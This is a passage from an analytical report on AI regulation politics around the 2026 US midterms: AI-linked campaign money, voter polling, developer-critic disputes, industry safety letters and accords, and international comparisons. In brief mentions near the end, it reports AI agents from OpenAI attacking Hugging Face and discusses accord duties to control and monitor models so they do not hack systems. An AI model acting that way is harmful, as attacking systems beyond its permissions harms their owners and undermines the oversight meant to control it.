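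Public First's losses also point to the swing. If voters were mainly punishing candidates for ties to the industry, Republicans who supported regulation should have done better. In Florida's 25th district, Democrat Jared Moskowitz, backed by Leading the Future, beat Republican Scott Singer, backed by Public First. The Straits Times' *US midterms* reports that the Republican-aligned Senate Leadership Fund, which has no particular connection with AI, spent more than $558 million and lost its five most expensive races. It also notes that the president's party usually loses seats in midterms, and that voters were angry about the cost of living and the war in Iran.

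South Carolina's Senate race is the strongest evidence that AI money hurts the candidates it supports. Groups linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on the Republican senator Darline Graham, whom her opponent, Annie Andrews, called "Data Center Darline". Andrews won in a state that Trump had carried by 18 points (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, *Dems made Big Tech a foil*). But Democrats also won the open Senate seat in Texas, so Andrews's win doesn't show how much the AI money hurt Graham.

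A better test would compare the swing in targeted seats with the swing in similar untargeted seats. Suppose the Democratic margin rose by 11 points in the targeted seats and by 10 points in untargeted seats with the same previous result, the same kind of incumbent and similar spending from other sources. The attacks could then account for about one point, which would decide only very close races. Without that matching, the comparison would mostly reflect campaign groups' ability to identify vulnerable incumbents.

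Even with a well-matched comparison, researchers might credit the groups with effects of the candidates' own campaigning. *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026) cites a finding that Democrats in more than 130 federal and gubernatorial races ran advertisements against technology companies or data centres. Researchers could partly avoid this problem by comparing neighbouring voters in the same race who live in different television markets, if only one market carried the groups' advertisements.

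The early tallies only count wins and losses, and Gage herself warns that the effects of the money and the wave are hard to separate. On a related question, The Blaze's *Don't be fooled by Bernie Sanders* (2026) reports a rough comparison by Adam Kovacevich, founder of the technology group Chamber of Progress, which found that Democratic candidates for governor did better if they did not support bans on data centres. That suggests an anti-AI message was unnecessary, but the comparison would need to account for how Republican each state was. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) reports that Democrats with hard-line positions on data centres won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia after long periods of Republican control.

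The size of the spending is another reason for doubt. Tomorrow Together spent $2.5 million on advertisements against Husted and Senator Roger Marshall of Kansas (Gold, 2026, *Democratic pro-AI regulation PAC spends against Senate Republicans*). In Ohio alone, the crypto industry spent $64 million trying to defeat Husted's opponent, Sherrod Brown. Husted's record may have hurt him more than the advertisements did. The League of Conservation Voters blamed his loss partly on his vote for data-centre tax breaks, and the Republicans' own Senate campaign committee had called data centres an "anchor hanging around Husted's neck".

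A swing against Republicans could explain every defeat except Gomez's. Showing that AI money hurts politicians of both parties would take more cases like his.

### What voters were voting on

In an NBC exit poll, 23% of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial" factor in their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a major one, which together make up the widely quoted 56% (Nazzaro and Frazin, *Voters fiercely reject data centers*). But Brent Buchanan, whose Republican firm Cygnal also polled voters after the election, said AI came last among the issues driving their vote, at 1% (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*).

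Both results can be true, because a voter can call five issues major factors but have only one main reason for her vote. Probably few people switched parties over AI, while many more saw it as a further reason to vote as they already intended. In the NBC poll, 76% of voters said they would oppose a data centre in their community. If Republican candidates won 45% of the vote, at least 21% of all voters, or nearly half of the party's supporters, must have opposed a local data centre and voted Republican anyway.

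Voters also decided on data centres directly. Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* cites a count of 41 local measures in ten states, 21 of them in Ohio, though trackers differ slightly on the total. The industry lost 40 of the 41, winning only in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra review of industrial projects. Some of the measures banned data centres or paused construction, others limited their energy use or required voters' approval, and a few were only advisory.

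The Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* describes the data-centre measures as the closest AI came to being directly on the ballot, and treats them as decisions about local land use. They were not votes on testing frontier models. People who vote against a data centre may be worried about their electricity bills or think it will bring too few jobs, and a testing law would help with neither. A local ban does not make a model safer if the developer trains it somewhere else.

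The exit poll does suggest voters would welcome some kind of rules, since two-thirds said AI would do society more harm than good. Buchanan's respondents also named AI companies among the industries they wanted Democrats to crack down on. But a crackdown could mean higher taxes or a construction ban as easily as a shared testing standard. Andrew Mamo, a communications adviser who worked with several Democratic campaigns, thought voters felt the world was moving faster and slipping out of their control, and were not angry about any one thing AI was doing.

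Linking testing to data centres could make testing more partisan. Newsweek rated every member of Congress on AI from 1 (sceptic) to 5 (booster), and Rouhandeh (2026), in *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms*, reports that most of the scores did not follow party lines. The clear exception was data centres, where Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97. Democrats may also be gaining an advantage on the issue. A Hart Research exit poll for the campaign group Climate Power put them 21 points ahead on it among battleground voters, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (2026). Climate Power has an interest in that result, but if it is right, Democrats have less reason to share credit for an AI law with Republicans.

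### What is left of the Republican side

A testing law with every Democrat's support needed 13 Republican senators to get past a filibuster before the election, and now needs four. So even if the cause lost some Republican allies in the election, the arithmetic for passing a bipartisan law got easier. The losses among Public First's Republicans matter less than they first appear, since some of those who lost, like Singer, were challengers who had never had a vote in Congress.

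The remaining Republicans' behaviour is harder to predict. Alex Jacquez of the progressive group Groundwork Collective expects members to be "much more frightened" of voters than of the industry's money. That is plausible for Republicans in competitive states, but many of those have just lost. Most senators did not face voters this year, and those from safe Republican states may still worry more about Trump and a primary challenge. Republicans also saw Governor Greg Abbott of Texas, once an enthusiast for AI development, halt new data-centre permits and lose anyway. His opponent called the halt a pause "in name only". Some Republicans may conclude that changing position does not help them, and others that Abbott should have acted sooner and with more conviction.

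A campaign group's threats give a Republican no reason to vote for a testing law if the group would attack her just as hard either way. Rouhandeh reports that by late October, AI-sceptic groups had spent $9 million attacking Republicans and under $1 million attacking Democrats. A Republican could easily see that as ordinary Democratic campaigning. Guardrails' attack on Gomez makes it somewhat more credible that the threat is about AI, but sparing a few Republicans who support regulation would be more convincing.

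Public First offers the corresponding reward, but Ricketts's victory is nearly its only success so far. Some evidence from the states suggests that Republicans can support AI rules and still win. Doug Fiefia won his race for the Utah Senate after defying the White House over HB 286, Axios reported in June. Byron Donalds won the governorship of Florida with Leading the Future's support and then endorsed state AI rules that the group's funders oppose.

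The two pro-regulation strategies could work together, with one making it politically damaging to side with the industry and the other protecting Republicans who don't. They also interfere with each other, because voters may not distinguish Anthropic's money from OpenAI's. After winning the New York primary, Lasher told both companies, "I won’t be taking my cues from either of you", as quoted by Fortune (2026). If all AI money becomes a political liability, a Republican who accepts Public First's help will have to explain that too.

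Some of the industry's donors have already pulled back. NDTV Profit reports that Brockman dropped a planned second gift of $25 million after OpenAI employees objected to the campaign against Bores, and that the investor Ron Conway also distanced himself from Leading the Future. The network still has more than $20 million and says it is preparing for 2028. It also needs to persuade fewer people than supporters of regulation do, because its allies only have to block a bill. Its spokesman, Jesse Hunt, said after the election that AI regulation "cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate" and advised supporters of regulation to build a broad coalition.

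## How developers and campaigners judge one another, and what they still sign together

A broad coalition for a testing law would have to include people who accuse one another of bad faith. On 14 September 2026, Trump wrote that there was a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres. RedState's *Trump* (2026) reports that he also mocked Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, for acting like a "perfect little angel". Fifteen days later, Trump and Amodei signed the same safety accord.

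### Doomers, accelerationists and oligarchs

Tran (2025), in *The Age of AI Anxiety*, sorts AI experts into three camps, following the Harvard law professor Jonathan Zittrain. Accelerationists want rapid development with little oversight. Safetyists fear catastrophe and want measures such as licensing and audits before release. Skeptics, such as Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, expect AI to change society roughly as electricity or the internet did, and worry more about bias, fraud and corporate concentration.

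These names describe beliefs, while most of the other labels in the debate are accusations. *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) uses the first of these names for Trump.

| Label | Who used it, and when | About whom |
|---|---|---|
| "Regulatory capture" | David Sacks, October 2025 | Anthropic |
| Accelerationist | Tran, October 2025; Basu, September 2026 | The investor Marc Andreessen; Trump |
| "Tech oligarchs" | Joe Allen, who works on Steve Bannon's podcast, 2025 | Leaders of AI companies |
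| "Doomer Industrial Complex" | Sacks, by September 2026 | People who warn about AI, including former Biden officials |
| "Hoax" | Trump, September 2026 | Fears of an AI takeover |

A doomer is someone who expects AI to end in catastrophe, but Trump and Sacks have turned the word into something close to a party label. Trump accused Democrats of stoking panic about AI and grouped it with the Russia investigation, climate change and his impeachments. A Republican senator who repeats a warning about bioweapons now risks sounding like one of the president's enemies, regardless of what her bill would do.

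Some of Trump's allies have also tried to make the warnings look alien. *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) describes a memo by a Trump political adviser that circulated in the White House that September. The memo attacks effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with charitable money, for putting "shrimp over families", and names Amodei as one of the people who built the movement's network. Amodei says he is not a member, and membership would not affect whether an AI model can break into a company's computers. The movement also has Democratic critics, including a donor with money in an AI company who called its beliefs "crazy".

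"Oligarch" is different because people in both parties use it or something like it. Allen told Woolf that Trump was presenting the "tech oligarchs" as the good guys, while politicians such as the Democrat Richard Blumenthal and the Republican Marsha Blackburn were signaling the opposite. Amodei can attract both labels because he warns about AI and runs one of the companies that profit most from it.

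### Sacks's charge and Anthropic's reply

Regulatory capture happens when an industry shapes regulation to benefit itself, often by making it harder for others to compete. On 13 October 2025, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark published an essay calling AI "a real and mysterious creature". Sacks, then the White House AI adviser, replied the next day. *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) reports that he accused the company of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting start-ups. The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* reports that Clark called the attack "perplexing".

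A week later, Amodei answered the economic charge in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025). He wrote that California's SB 53, which Anthropic had endorsed, exempted companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue, and that Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption. He also argued that Anthropic had no reason to harm start-ups because they were among its most important customers.

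Amodei evidently thought Sacks had also questioned Anthropic's political loyalty, and he spent much of the statement responding to that. He quoted Vice President JD Vance approvingly, mentioned a $200 million defence agreement, and cited a conservative think tank's finding that Anthropic's model was less politically biased than most rivals. He wanted AI to be a matter of "policy over politics". Nolan (2025), in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*, reports that Hoffman, a technology investor and prominent Democratic donor, took the company's side. Hoffman's support probably did not help Amodei look nonpartisan.

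The argument resumed in August 2026, after the investor Gavin Baker claimed that Amodei had talked of Anthropic becoming perhaps the only private company in the world. Anthropic called this "complete and utter nonsense". According to Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, Amodei then wrote on X that the effect of regulation "really depends on what the 'regulation' consists of", and that Anthropic tried to propose rules that slowed the largest developers and helped smaller ones. Sacks responded by comparing an AI regulator to the offices that license American drivers. He predicted that models would wait in long queues for approval while China carried on.

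Sacks is making one claim about Anthropic's motives and another about the effect of its proposals, and outsiders can check only the second. SB 53's exemption mostly resolves the second concern for start-ups, but not for medium-sized developers. If compliance cost $5 million a year, it would take 1% of the revenue of a company just over the threshold but less than 0.01% of Anthropic's, which was running at about $65 billion a year by August 2026. Large developers would have a much greater advantage under licensing, because a small developer might run out of money while waiting for permission. The capture charge is therefore strongest against licensing and weakest against a duty to publish safety plans, the main requirement of the law Anthropic had just supported.

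The accusation also reflects a real disagreement. Sacks wrote that Amodei thinks frontier AI is too powerful to distribute, while he himself thinks it is too powerful to centralise. Amodei had written in his post that AI's need for computing power tends to concentrate economic power, but that he wanted rules to leave room for open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. A shared testing standard would have to address this disagreement, because a developer can correct or withdraw a model it runs itself but cannot recall one that thousands of people have already copied.

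Kahn replies to Sacks that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants even though food safety rules are easier for large chains to follow. A rule can give big companies some advantage and still leave the public better off. The comparison slightly understates the risk to competition from AI rules, because opening a restaurant costs far less than training a frontier model. There are so few frontier developers that losing even one to compliance costs would matter more.

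### The case for distrusting developers

Sacks suspects that developers want regulation, while the AI Now Institute, a research organisation that campaigns against corporate control of AI, suspects that they don't. It points out that in 2023 the companies said they were very worried about safety and wanted rules. OpenAI's Sam Altman told Congress that regulation was "essential", but fifteen months later the company was lobbying against California's SB 1047, which covered only a narrow class of advanced models. Anthropic first opposed the bill, then told the governor that its benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but added "we are not certain of this".

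On this account, the companies supported regulation only while it was hypothetical. AI Now also objects to the mostly voluntary arrangements that came out of that period. The American and British government safety institutes developed testing standards with companies such as Anthropic and Scale AI. AI Now concluded from this that the industry had persuaded governments to coordinate regulation with it.

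A company can honestly want one federal law and oppose a state bill. But that position requires nothing of the company until Congress passes a law, so AI Now has good reason to give it little weight. The companies' later conduct is mixed. Anthropic and OpenAI both supported the Illinois law, which includes outside audits, but OpenAI's president helped pay for an election campaign against stricter rules.

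A rule can be good even if a company supports it for selfish reasons. In Yandle's example, bootleggers supported Sunday closing laws because they profited from them, but the laws still closed the bars. Someone who distrusts Anthropic can check who chooses the auditor, who reads the results and what happens when a model fails. If the answers are satisfactory, Anthropic's motives matter much less.

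Most legislators and voters will not check how strong a bill is, so a developer's endorsement gives them information about it. Suppose a senator thinks a testing bill is equally likely to be weak or strong, and believes that developers endorse 80% of weak bills and 20% of strong ones. After a developer endorses the bill, she should think it has an 80% chance of being weak. If she believed that developers endorsed 60% of strong bills, that figure would be only 57%. Her distrust is reasonable given what she knows, and the companies could reduce it by supporting more rules that burden them. A colleague who agrees with Sacks may see the same endorsement as a sign that the bill will crush start-ups.

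This is a serious problem for a shared testing standard, because testers need developers' models and expertise. Sponsors could take technical advice from the companies and ask others to endorse the bill. But if the companies' role came out later, it would look like concealment, so publishing the advice would be safer. How much a company's endorsement hurts a bill is uncertain. The closest evidence comes from the Engagious focus groups, where warnings attributed to AI executives failed to convince conservatives, but those executives were describing a danger, not backing a bill.

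### Ethics researchers and safety researchers

AI Now's distrust also comes from an older dispute between AI-ethics and AI-safety researchers over whether to prioritize present harms or a future catastrophe. In 2023, governments gave much of their attention to catastrophe. AI Now argues that this focus often "eclipsed" the harms people were already suffering and distracted from enforcing existing laws against companies.

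Kamala Harris tried to connect the two during Britain's AI Safety Summit that November. She called the existential threats profound, then pointed to other threats that were already causing harm and that, "to many people, also feel existential". AI Now presents her remarks as an implicit rebuke to the summit's agenda.

Some critics think that talk of catastrophe is salesmanship. The investor Roger McNamee told Woolf that companies trying to raise trillions of dollars have to make their product look revolutionary, so they started discussing "p-doom", the probability that AI destroys humanity. This is hard to reconcile with what some employees say. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%, and said that the company did not yet have a plan for making superintelligence safe. A company would not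 normally want its staff to tell customers this, so Hubinger probably believes what he says, though he could be wrong about the risk.

According to Tran, splits between safetyists and skeptics have "often stalled concrete regulatory action" and left the field to accelerationists. Tran does not name a bill that failed for this reason, and AI Now attributes the defeat of SB 1047 to the industry and to Democratic members of Congress, eight of whom wrote to the governor about the bill's effect on innovation. AI Now criticised the companies for fighting the bill, even though it was mainly about catastrophe. The split has probably made the two groups slower to work together, but it has not stopped ethics advocates from siding with a safety bill against developers.

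### What rivals have signed

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on catastrophic risks, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, AI that would outperform the best human minds. The institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* makes lifting the ban conditional on broad scientific consensus that development would be safe and controllable, and on strong public support. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* names Bannon and the conservative commentator Glenn Beck among the signatories, along with Susan Rice, a national security adviser to Barack Obama. More than 50,000 people had signed by the time the Center for AI Safety published *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, which called the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open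 letter on AI safety.

In July 2026, employees of frontier developers published their own letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that automating AI research could speed up progress until nobody understood or controlled the results, and that each company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier". The letter had 1,171 signatories in one copy and 1,224 in a later count. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, the signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and senior researchers at Meta and Google DeepMind.

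On 9 September, OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules, Reuters reported in *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026). Three weeks later, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using the term he now prefers for AI. The other signatories were Amodei, Musk for xAI, Nvidia's Jensen Huang, Google's Sundar Pichai, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* notes that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the meeting but did not sign.

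| Document | Who signed | What it obliges them to do | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence statement (October 2025) | More than 50,000 people, including prominent figures on the left and right | Nothing; it calls for a ban | Nobody |
| *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026) | About 1,200 employees of frontier developers | Nothing; it makes a request to the US government | Nobody |
| OpenAI's call for national rules (September 2026) | OpenAI | Nothing until Congress passes a law | Nobody until then |
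| White House Accord (September 2026) | Trump and executives of six companies | Control and monitor models, check those controls, hire an outside evaluator, have a board committee oversee the work | The companies themselves; it has no legal force |

### Whether breadth came from leaving out obligations

*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, by the blogger thezvi, praises the drafting of the employees' letter because people could sign it without agreeing on when to slow AI down, or even on how dangerous it is. The letter calls for preparation instead of an immediate slowdown, avoids words such as "pause", and does not spell out the danger of extinction.

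The signatories' comments support this reading. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and could do more harm than good, but preferred a planned approach to a panicked one. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI did not know what form the tools should take and hoped they would not become excessive. Neither would probably have signed a letter asking Congress for a licensing agency.

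A letter like this can still be useful. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who now works at Thinking Machines, signed because he thought it would establish "common knowledge" that developers may need to coordinate. A company that would slow down if its rivals did has little reason to propose a slowdown until it knows they might agree. Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic responded favourably, while Meta declined to comment.

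In September, Amodei proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. Hindustan Times' *Trump slams AI critics after Anthropic CEO, OpenAI chief raise alarm* reports that Altman agreed to this, while Musk said only that "Dario is right". The letter may have made that exchange easier, but the Hugging Face attack, which OpenAI disclosed a week before the letter appeared, may have done so too.

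The superintelligence statement makes a drastic demand, but it drew broad support because most of its famous signatories have no AI model to give up and because it leaves open who would declare a scientific consensus or enforce the ban. Bannon and Rice would very likely disagree about both. Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI “superintelligence”* (2025) reports that Silicon Valley ignored the same institute's 2023 call for a six-month pause.

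The White House Accord contains fairly specific duties. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes the requirement that companies ensure their models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". But the accord has no shared testing standard or penalty. Each company finds its own evaluator, and the four layers of control do not specify which tests the evaluator should run. If an evaluator finds a serious problem, it reports to a committee of the company's own board.

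Two weeks earlier, Trump had rejected new rules, saying the government already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over the companies, so he could sign the accord without changing his position. Amodei could sign because the text says it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time, though it leaves open whether there should be a law. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start", whereas Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to Trump.

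Developers have accepted voluntary terms from presidents of both parties. Fifteen companies made commitments to Joe Biden in 2023, and Apple joined them in July 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024). Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed Trump's June 2026 order on reviewing frontier models. Partisan attacks on a company evidently do not stop it from signing such terms, perhaps because refusing a president is riskier than making an unenforceable promise.

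These four documents cannot show how much support is lost with each added obligation, because they asked different people for different things. Bannon, for example, could not have signed a letter for AI company employees. Some agreements have also kept broad support while imposing obligations. Tran describes SB 53 as a compromise that gave each camp something: safetyists got recognition of catastrophic risk, skeptics got transparency and protection for whistleblowers, and accelerationists got lighter duties than in SB 1047 and a fund for public computing. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who had opposed SB 1047, praised SB 53. However, several large companies opposed it, and it had dropped the audits in SB 1047.

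The Illinois law is a better counter-example because it restored outside audits, bound the companies that supported it, and passed the House with no votes against. It also specifies who may carry out an audit and what it must cover, while the White House Accord leaves both decisions to each company. The accord's signatories have promised to meet regularly to update their safety standards. If they propose a common test that one of their own models could fail, it will be much clearer how many of the six companies would accept an obligation.

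## Agreement between countries and in other party systems

Nearly all the disputes so far have taken place in the United States, which has two large parties, a 60-vote threshold in the Senate and a president who can veto bills. Some of the American pattern may come from those arrangements and have little to do with AI. In a parliament with seven or eight parties, a populist party can vote for a testing law without handing a victory to its only rival, so partisan framing should do less damage to coalitions. But populist parties in such parliaments hold their own seats, and a majority may depend on them.

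### Preferences in seven countries

In a conjoint experiment, researchers show people pairs of proposals with randomly combined features and ask them to choose one from each pair. Because each feature appears alongside many combinations of the others, the researchers can estimate how much that feature alone changes people's choices.

*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) reports a conjoint experiment conducted in December 2025 with 14,239 people in seven countries. Respondents compared nine pairs of proposals, three each on AI in the workplace, in policing and in war. Each proposal aimed at either safety or innovation, came from either governments or technology firms, and applied either nationally or internationally.

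People chose proposals aimed at safety 12 percentage points more often than proposals aimed at innovation. They also preferred governments to firms and international rules to national ones, but those differences were only about a quarter as large. The preferences also varied by country.

| Country | Safety or innovation | Governments or firms | National or international |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Safety | Firms, slightly | International |
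| China | No clear preference | Governments | National |
| Germany | Safety | Governments | International |
| India | Safety, modestly | No clear preference | International |
| South Africa | Safety | No clear preference | International |
| United Kingdom | Safety | Governments | International |
| United States | Safety | Governments | No clear preference |

The two countries that lead in AI are the only ones without a preference for international rules, and a global testing standard would achieve little if they didn't take part.

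Left–right ideology predicted neither support for regulation in general nor any of the three preferences, although Lundgren and Tallberg had expected left-leaning people to favor government rules more. People who saw AI as risky or unpredictable, or who expected it to harm them personally, cared more about safety.

This is good evidence that AI regulation is not a left–right issue everywhere, but weaker evidence about parties. The study measured ideology with three questions about income equality, public ownership and the government's responsibilities, so it would not group a Republican who likes public spending, or a Democrat who dislikes it, with their party. The main analysis of ideology also pools all seven countries, which could hide a divide in one of them. A party split over working with other countries, like the one in the Fox poll described earlier, would average out to "no clear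 preference", which was the experiment's result for Americans.

The proposals also didn't name a politician or party or concern frontier models, which are the things that divide people in practice. Battiston and colleagues' experiment with speeches included German and Italian samples, but it did not vary the politician's party there either. So there is still no good test of whether party cues on AI are weaker in countries with more parties.

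### What Germans thought of the EU's rules

A German survey suggests that support for AI regulation is more closely tied to people's opinions of the planned rules than to their party preference. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025) analysed telephone responses from 1,506 people in June 2023, when the European Union was still negotiating its AI Act. About 90% wanted legal requirements for AI. In a Bayesian network, a statistical map of which answers help to predict others, opinions on whether the EU's planned rules were strict enough explained 33% of the variation in support for legal requirements, while voting intention explained 13%.

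In the model, 93% of people who thought the rules too lenient wanted legal requirements, compared with 73% of those who thought them too strict. Left-wing and right-wing voters differed less, at 94% and 88%.

The comparison slightly understates the role of ideology, because whether someone thinks the rules are too strict partly reflects whether they want rules at all. Only 23% of respondents had heard of the EU's plans, so most were also judging rules that were new to them. Whether they worried about AI becoming uncontrollable explained 88% of the variation in their opinions of the rules. Most likely, worry about AI leads people to want more regulation and to find any existing rules inadequate, which fits the seven-country results.

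Voting intention mattered more among people who saw AI as a risk, explaining 21% of the variation among them. But the study combines right-wing parties into one group, so it cannot show whether supporters of the populist Alternative for Germany differed from those of the Christian Democrats.

### Two votes in the European Parliament

On 13 March 2024, the European Parliament approved the AI Act by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions. The Christian Democrats, Social Democrats, liberals and Greens held roughly 490 of the 705 seats, so at least about 30 of the yes votes must have come from the left-wing group, the conservative and nationalist right, or members outside any group.

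This agreement was on binding duties. Under the Act, developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, a tenth of the threshold in the FRONTIER Act, have to test them, reduce serious risks and report incidents. The Parliament's two lead negotiators came from different groups. Brando Benifei, an Italian Social Democrat, said the law would protect the rights of workers and citizens. Dragoș Tudorache, a Romanian liberal, said it tied AI to Europe's fundamental values. Members of most parties could comfortably make either argument.

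The Parliament's rules helped too. No party controls it the way a party controls the US Senate, so a group can support one bill and oppose the next without helping to keep anyone in office. Most decisions at a bill's first reading need only a majority of the votes cast, so a member who dislikes a bill but does not want to defeat it can abstain. In the Senate, by contrast, missing a cloture vote has the same effect as voting no.

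A multi-party chamber can also make it easier to loosen a law. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, which included a delay to the AI Act's duties for high-risk uses such as hiring, and the Parliament backed a delay in 2026. The 2024 election gave the European People's Party, the main centre-right group, two possible majorities, one with the centre and one with the groups to its right, and it can choose between them bill by bill. Centre-left members therefore have less power to preserve a bargain than the 2024 result suggests.

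Neither vote provides much evidence about populist framing, because both bills were long packages and a nationalist who voted yes may have cared about only one clause.

### Billionaires and British voters

Populists of the left and right vote for different parties in Britain, which makes it a more direct test of whether a common adversary can unite them. *UK Compass*, a study by Diffusion.Au and CPS Insights, found that "reining in" billionaires was the only frame it tested that bridged the divide between the Greens and Reform UK, the populist party of the right. YouGov collected the data between 27 November and 19 December 2025, with a weighted sample of 2,774 adults. The study also gives strategic advice to campaigners for AI regulation, so its sponsors had a reason to look for a message that works.

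The survey asked whether people would rather curb the "unchecked power" of billionaires or help businesses and engineers grow the economy. Overall, 63.5% chose the first and 27.1% the second.

| Voting intention | Rein in billionaires | Support business | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 47% | 49% | 4% |
| Reform UK | 55% | 34% | 11% |
| Labour | 62% | 31% | 7% |
| Green | 90% | 6% | 4% |

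The wording quoted in the study mentions neither AI nor regulation. Every respondent got the same question, so there was no control group to show whether talking about billionaires increases support for an AI law. Mentioning billionaires may not be needed. In the same survey, 85% wanted stronger laws to make AI safe and 78% wanted the government to be able to investigate, audit and halt risky systems, both larger majorities than the billionaire question drew, although neither question blamed anyone.

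The alliance would also be fragile once somebody named a particular billionaire. Among Reform voters, 44% had a favourable view of Elon Musk, who owns an AI company, compared with 3% of Green voters. In a campaign against "billionaires", each group can imagine different ones, much as it can with Laclau's vague symbols, but a hearing on Musk's models would make Green and Reform politicians take sides.

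They might also disagree about who should regulate AI. According to *UK Compass*, voters who are worried about AI tend to move to the Greens if they still believe that the state can act, and to Reform if they do not. Its regional figures support this only loosely. Total distrust of the government on AI was lower in Scotland (51%) than in the East Midlands (64%), yet Reform's support had risen by 21 points in Scotland and 11 in the East Midlands. If the explanation is right, the two groups could block a bill that favoured the industry but then disagree about a testing agency. An independent regulator might suit both better than a government office. Independent regulators had the highest net rating of any institution in the survey (+26), while the government's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models, scored −8, mostly because 54% of people had no opinion of it.

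The British case also suggests that party conflict is not the only cause of the American deadlock. The institute has no statutory powers and can test models only if developers cooperate. Conservative and Labour governments both promised to put it on a legal footing. Labour has had a large majority in the House of Commons since 2024 and faces no filibuster, but it has not introduced a bill to do so. Cross-party agreement on the principle was evidently not enough to make a government spend time on it or risk a quarrel with the companies.

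### Winning the race with China

In the British survey, AI companies' net rating fell from −24 to −33 when the question described them as American. Emphasizing a company's nationality can thus serve some of the same purpose as invoking "the elite" in populist framing, by giving people of all parties an opponent outside their own country.

In Washington, the opponent in debates about AI is China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said that America's "biggest risk" on AI is China getting ahead (Seth, 2026). Politicians and lobbyists, including Erin Houchin and David Sacks, have used the race with China to argue against state laws and licensing. The argument is that every week a model spends in testing gives Chinese developers another week to catch up.

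The strength of the race argument depends on whether developers may keep working on their next model while the current one is being tested. Suppose American models are six months ahead of Chinese ones, and a test before release takes one month. If developers can keep working during the test, the lead in released models falls to five months and stays there. If they have to stop training until the test is over, they lose another month with each new model, and the lead is gone after six models. The race is therefore a much better argument against licences for training than against tests before release.

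The same frame has helped justify export controls, which restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that the Commerce Department tightened the controls on 16 November 2026, including for overseas data centres where Chinese firms rent computing power. Bessent said the most advanced chip China could buy under licence was Nvidia's second-tier H200.

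Rivalry with China leads politicians to favour whatever seems to widen America's lead, even when it hurts industry, as export controls do by costing an American company sales. A senator who believes in the race could consistently support both chip controls and a one-month test, because controls that added two months to the lead would more than make up for the delay. She would find it harder to explain why speed matters so much when the danger comes from an American model, as it did when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. According to the Straits Times, Bessent holds that staying ahead is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers already use. That is a reason to worry about Chinese models, but it does not make an untested American model any safer.

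No experiment appears to have compared the race argument with other arguments about the same testing bill, and the polls described earlier do not establish how much it sways voters.

### Paris and the renamed institutes

In February 2025, about 60 countries, including China, signed a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI at a summit in Paris. The United States and Britain refused. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that excessive regulation could kill a transformative industry. The British government complained that the statement lacked practical detail on global governance and did not deal properly with national security.

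A Republican administration and a Labour government thus formed a small blocking coalition, rejecting the same text for reasons that hardly overlapped. Firmer language on security might have won Britain over, but firmer language on governance would probably have made the American objection worse. The refusal also did not follow national rivalries, since China signed and the United States and Britain, close allies of most of the other signatories, did not.

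Both governments then renamed their testing bodies. Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute that same month. In June 2025 the Commerce Department turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and gave it the added job of guarding against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. The centre still evaluates models for dangers such as help with cyberattacks and biological weapons, and it also studies foreign rivals' models.

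Government testing continued under the new name. Some officials who disliked the word "safety", which they associated with the previous administration, could accept much of the same work as a matter of national security and standards. But this reframing also narrowed the centre's purpose. Because its tasks include shielding American companies from foreign rules, the centre will find it harder to persuade other governments that its test results are impartial, and a shared international standard would need that trust.

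### Talks between Washington and Beijing

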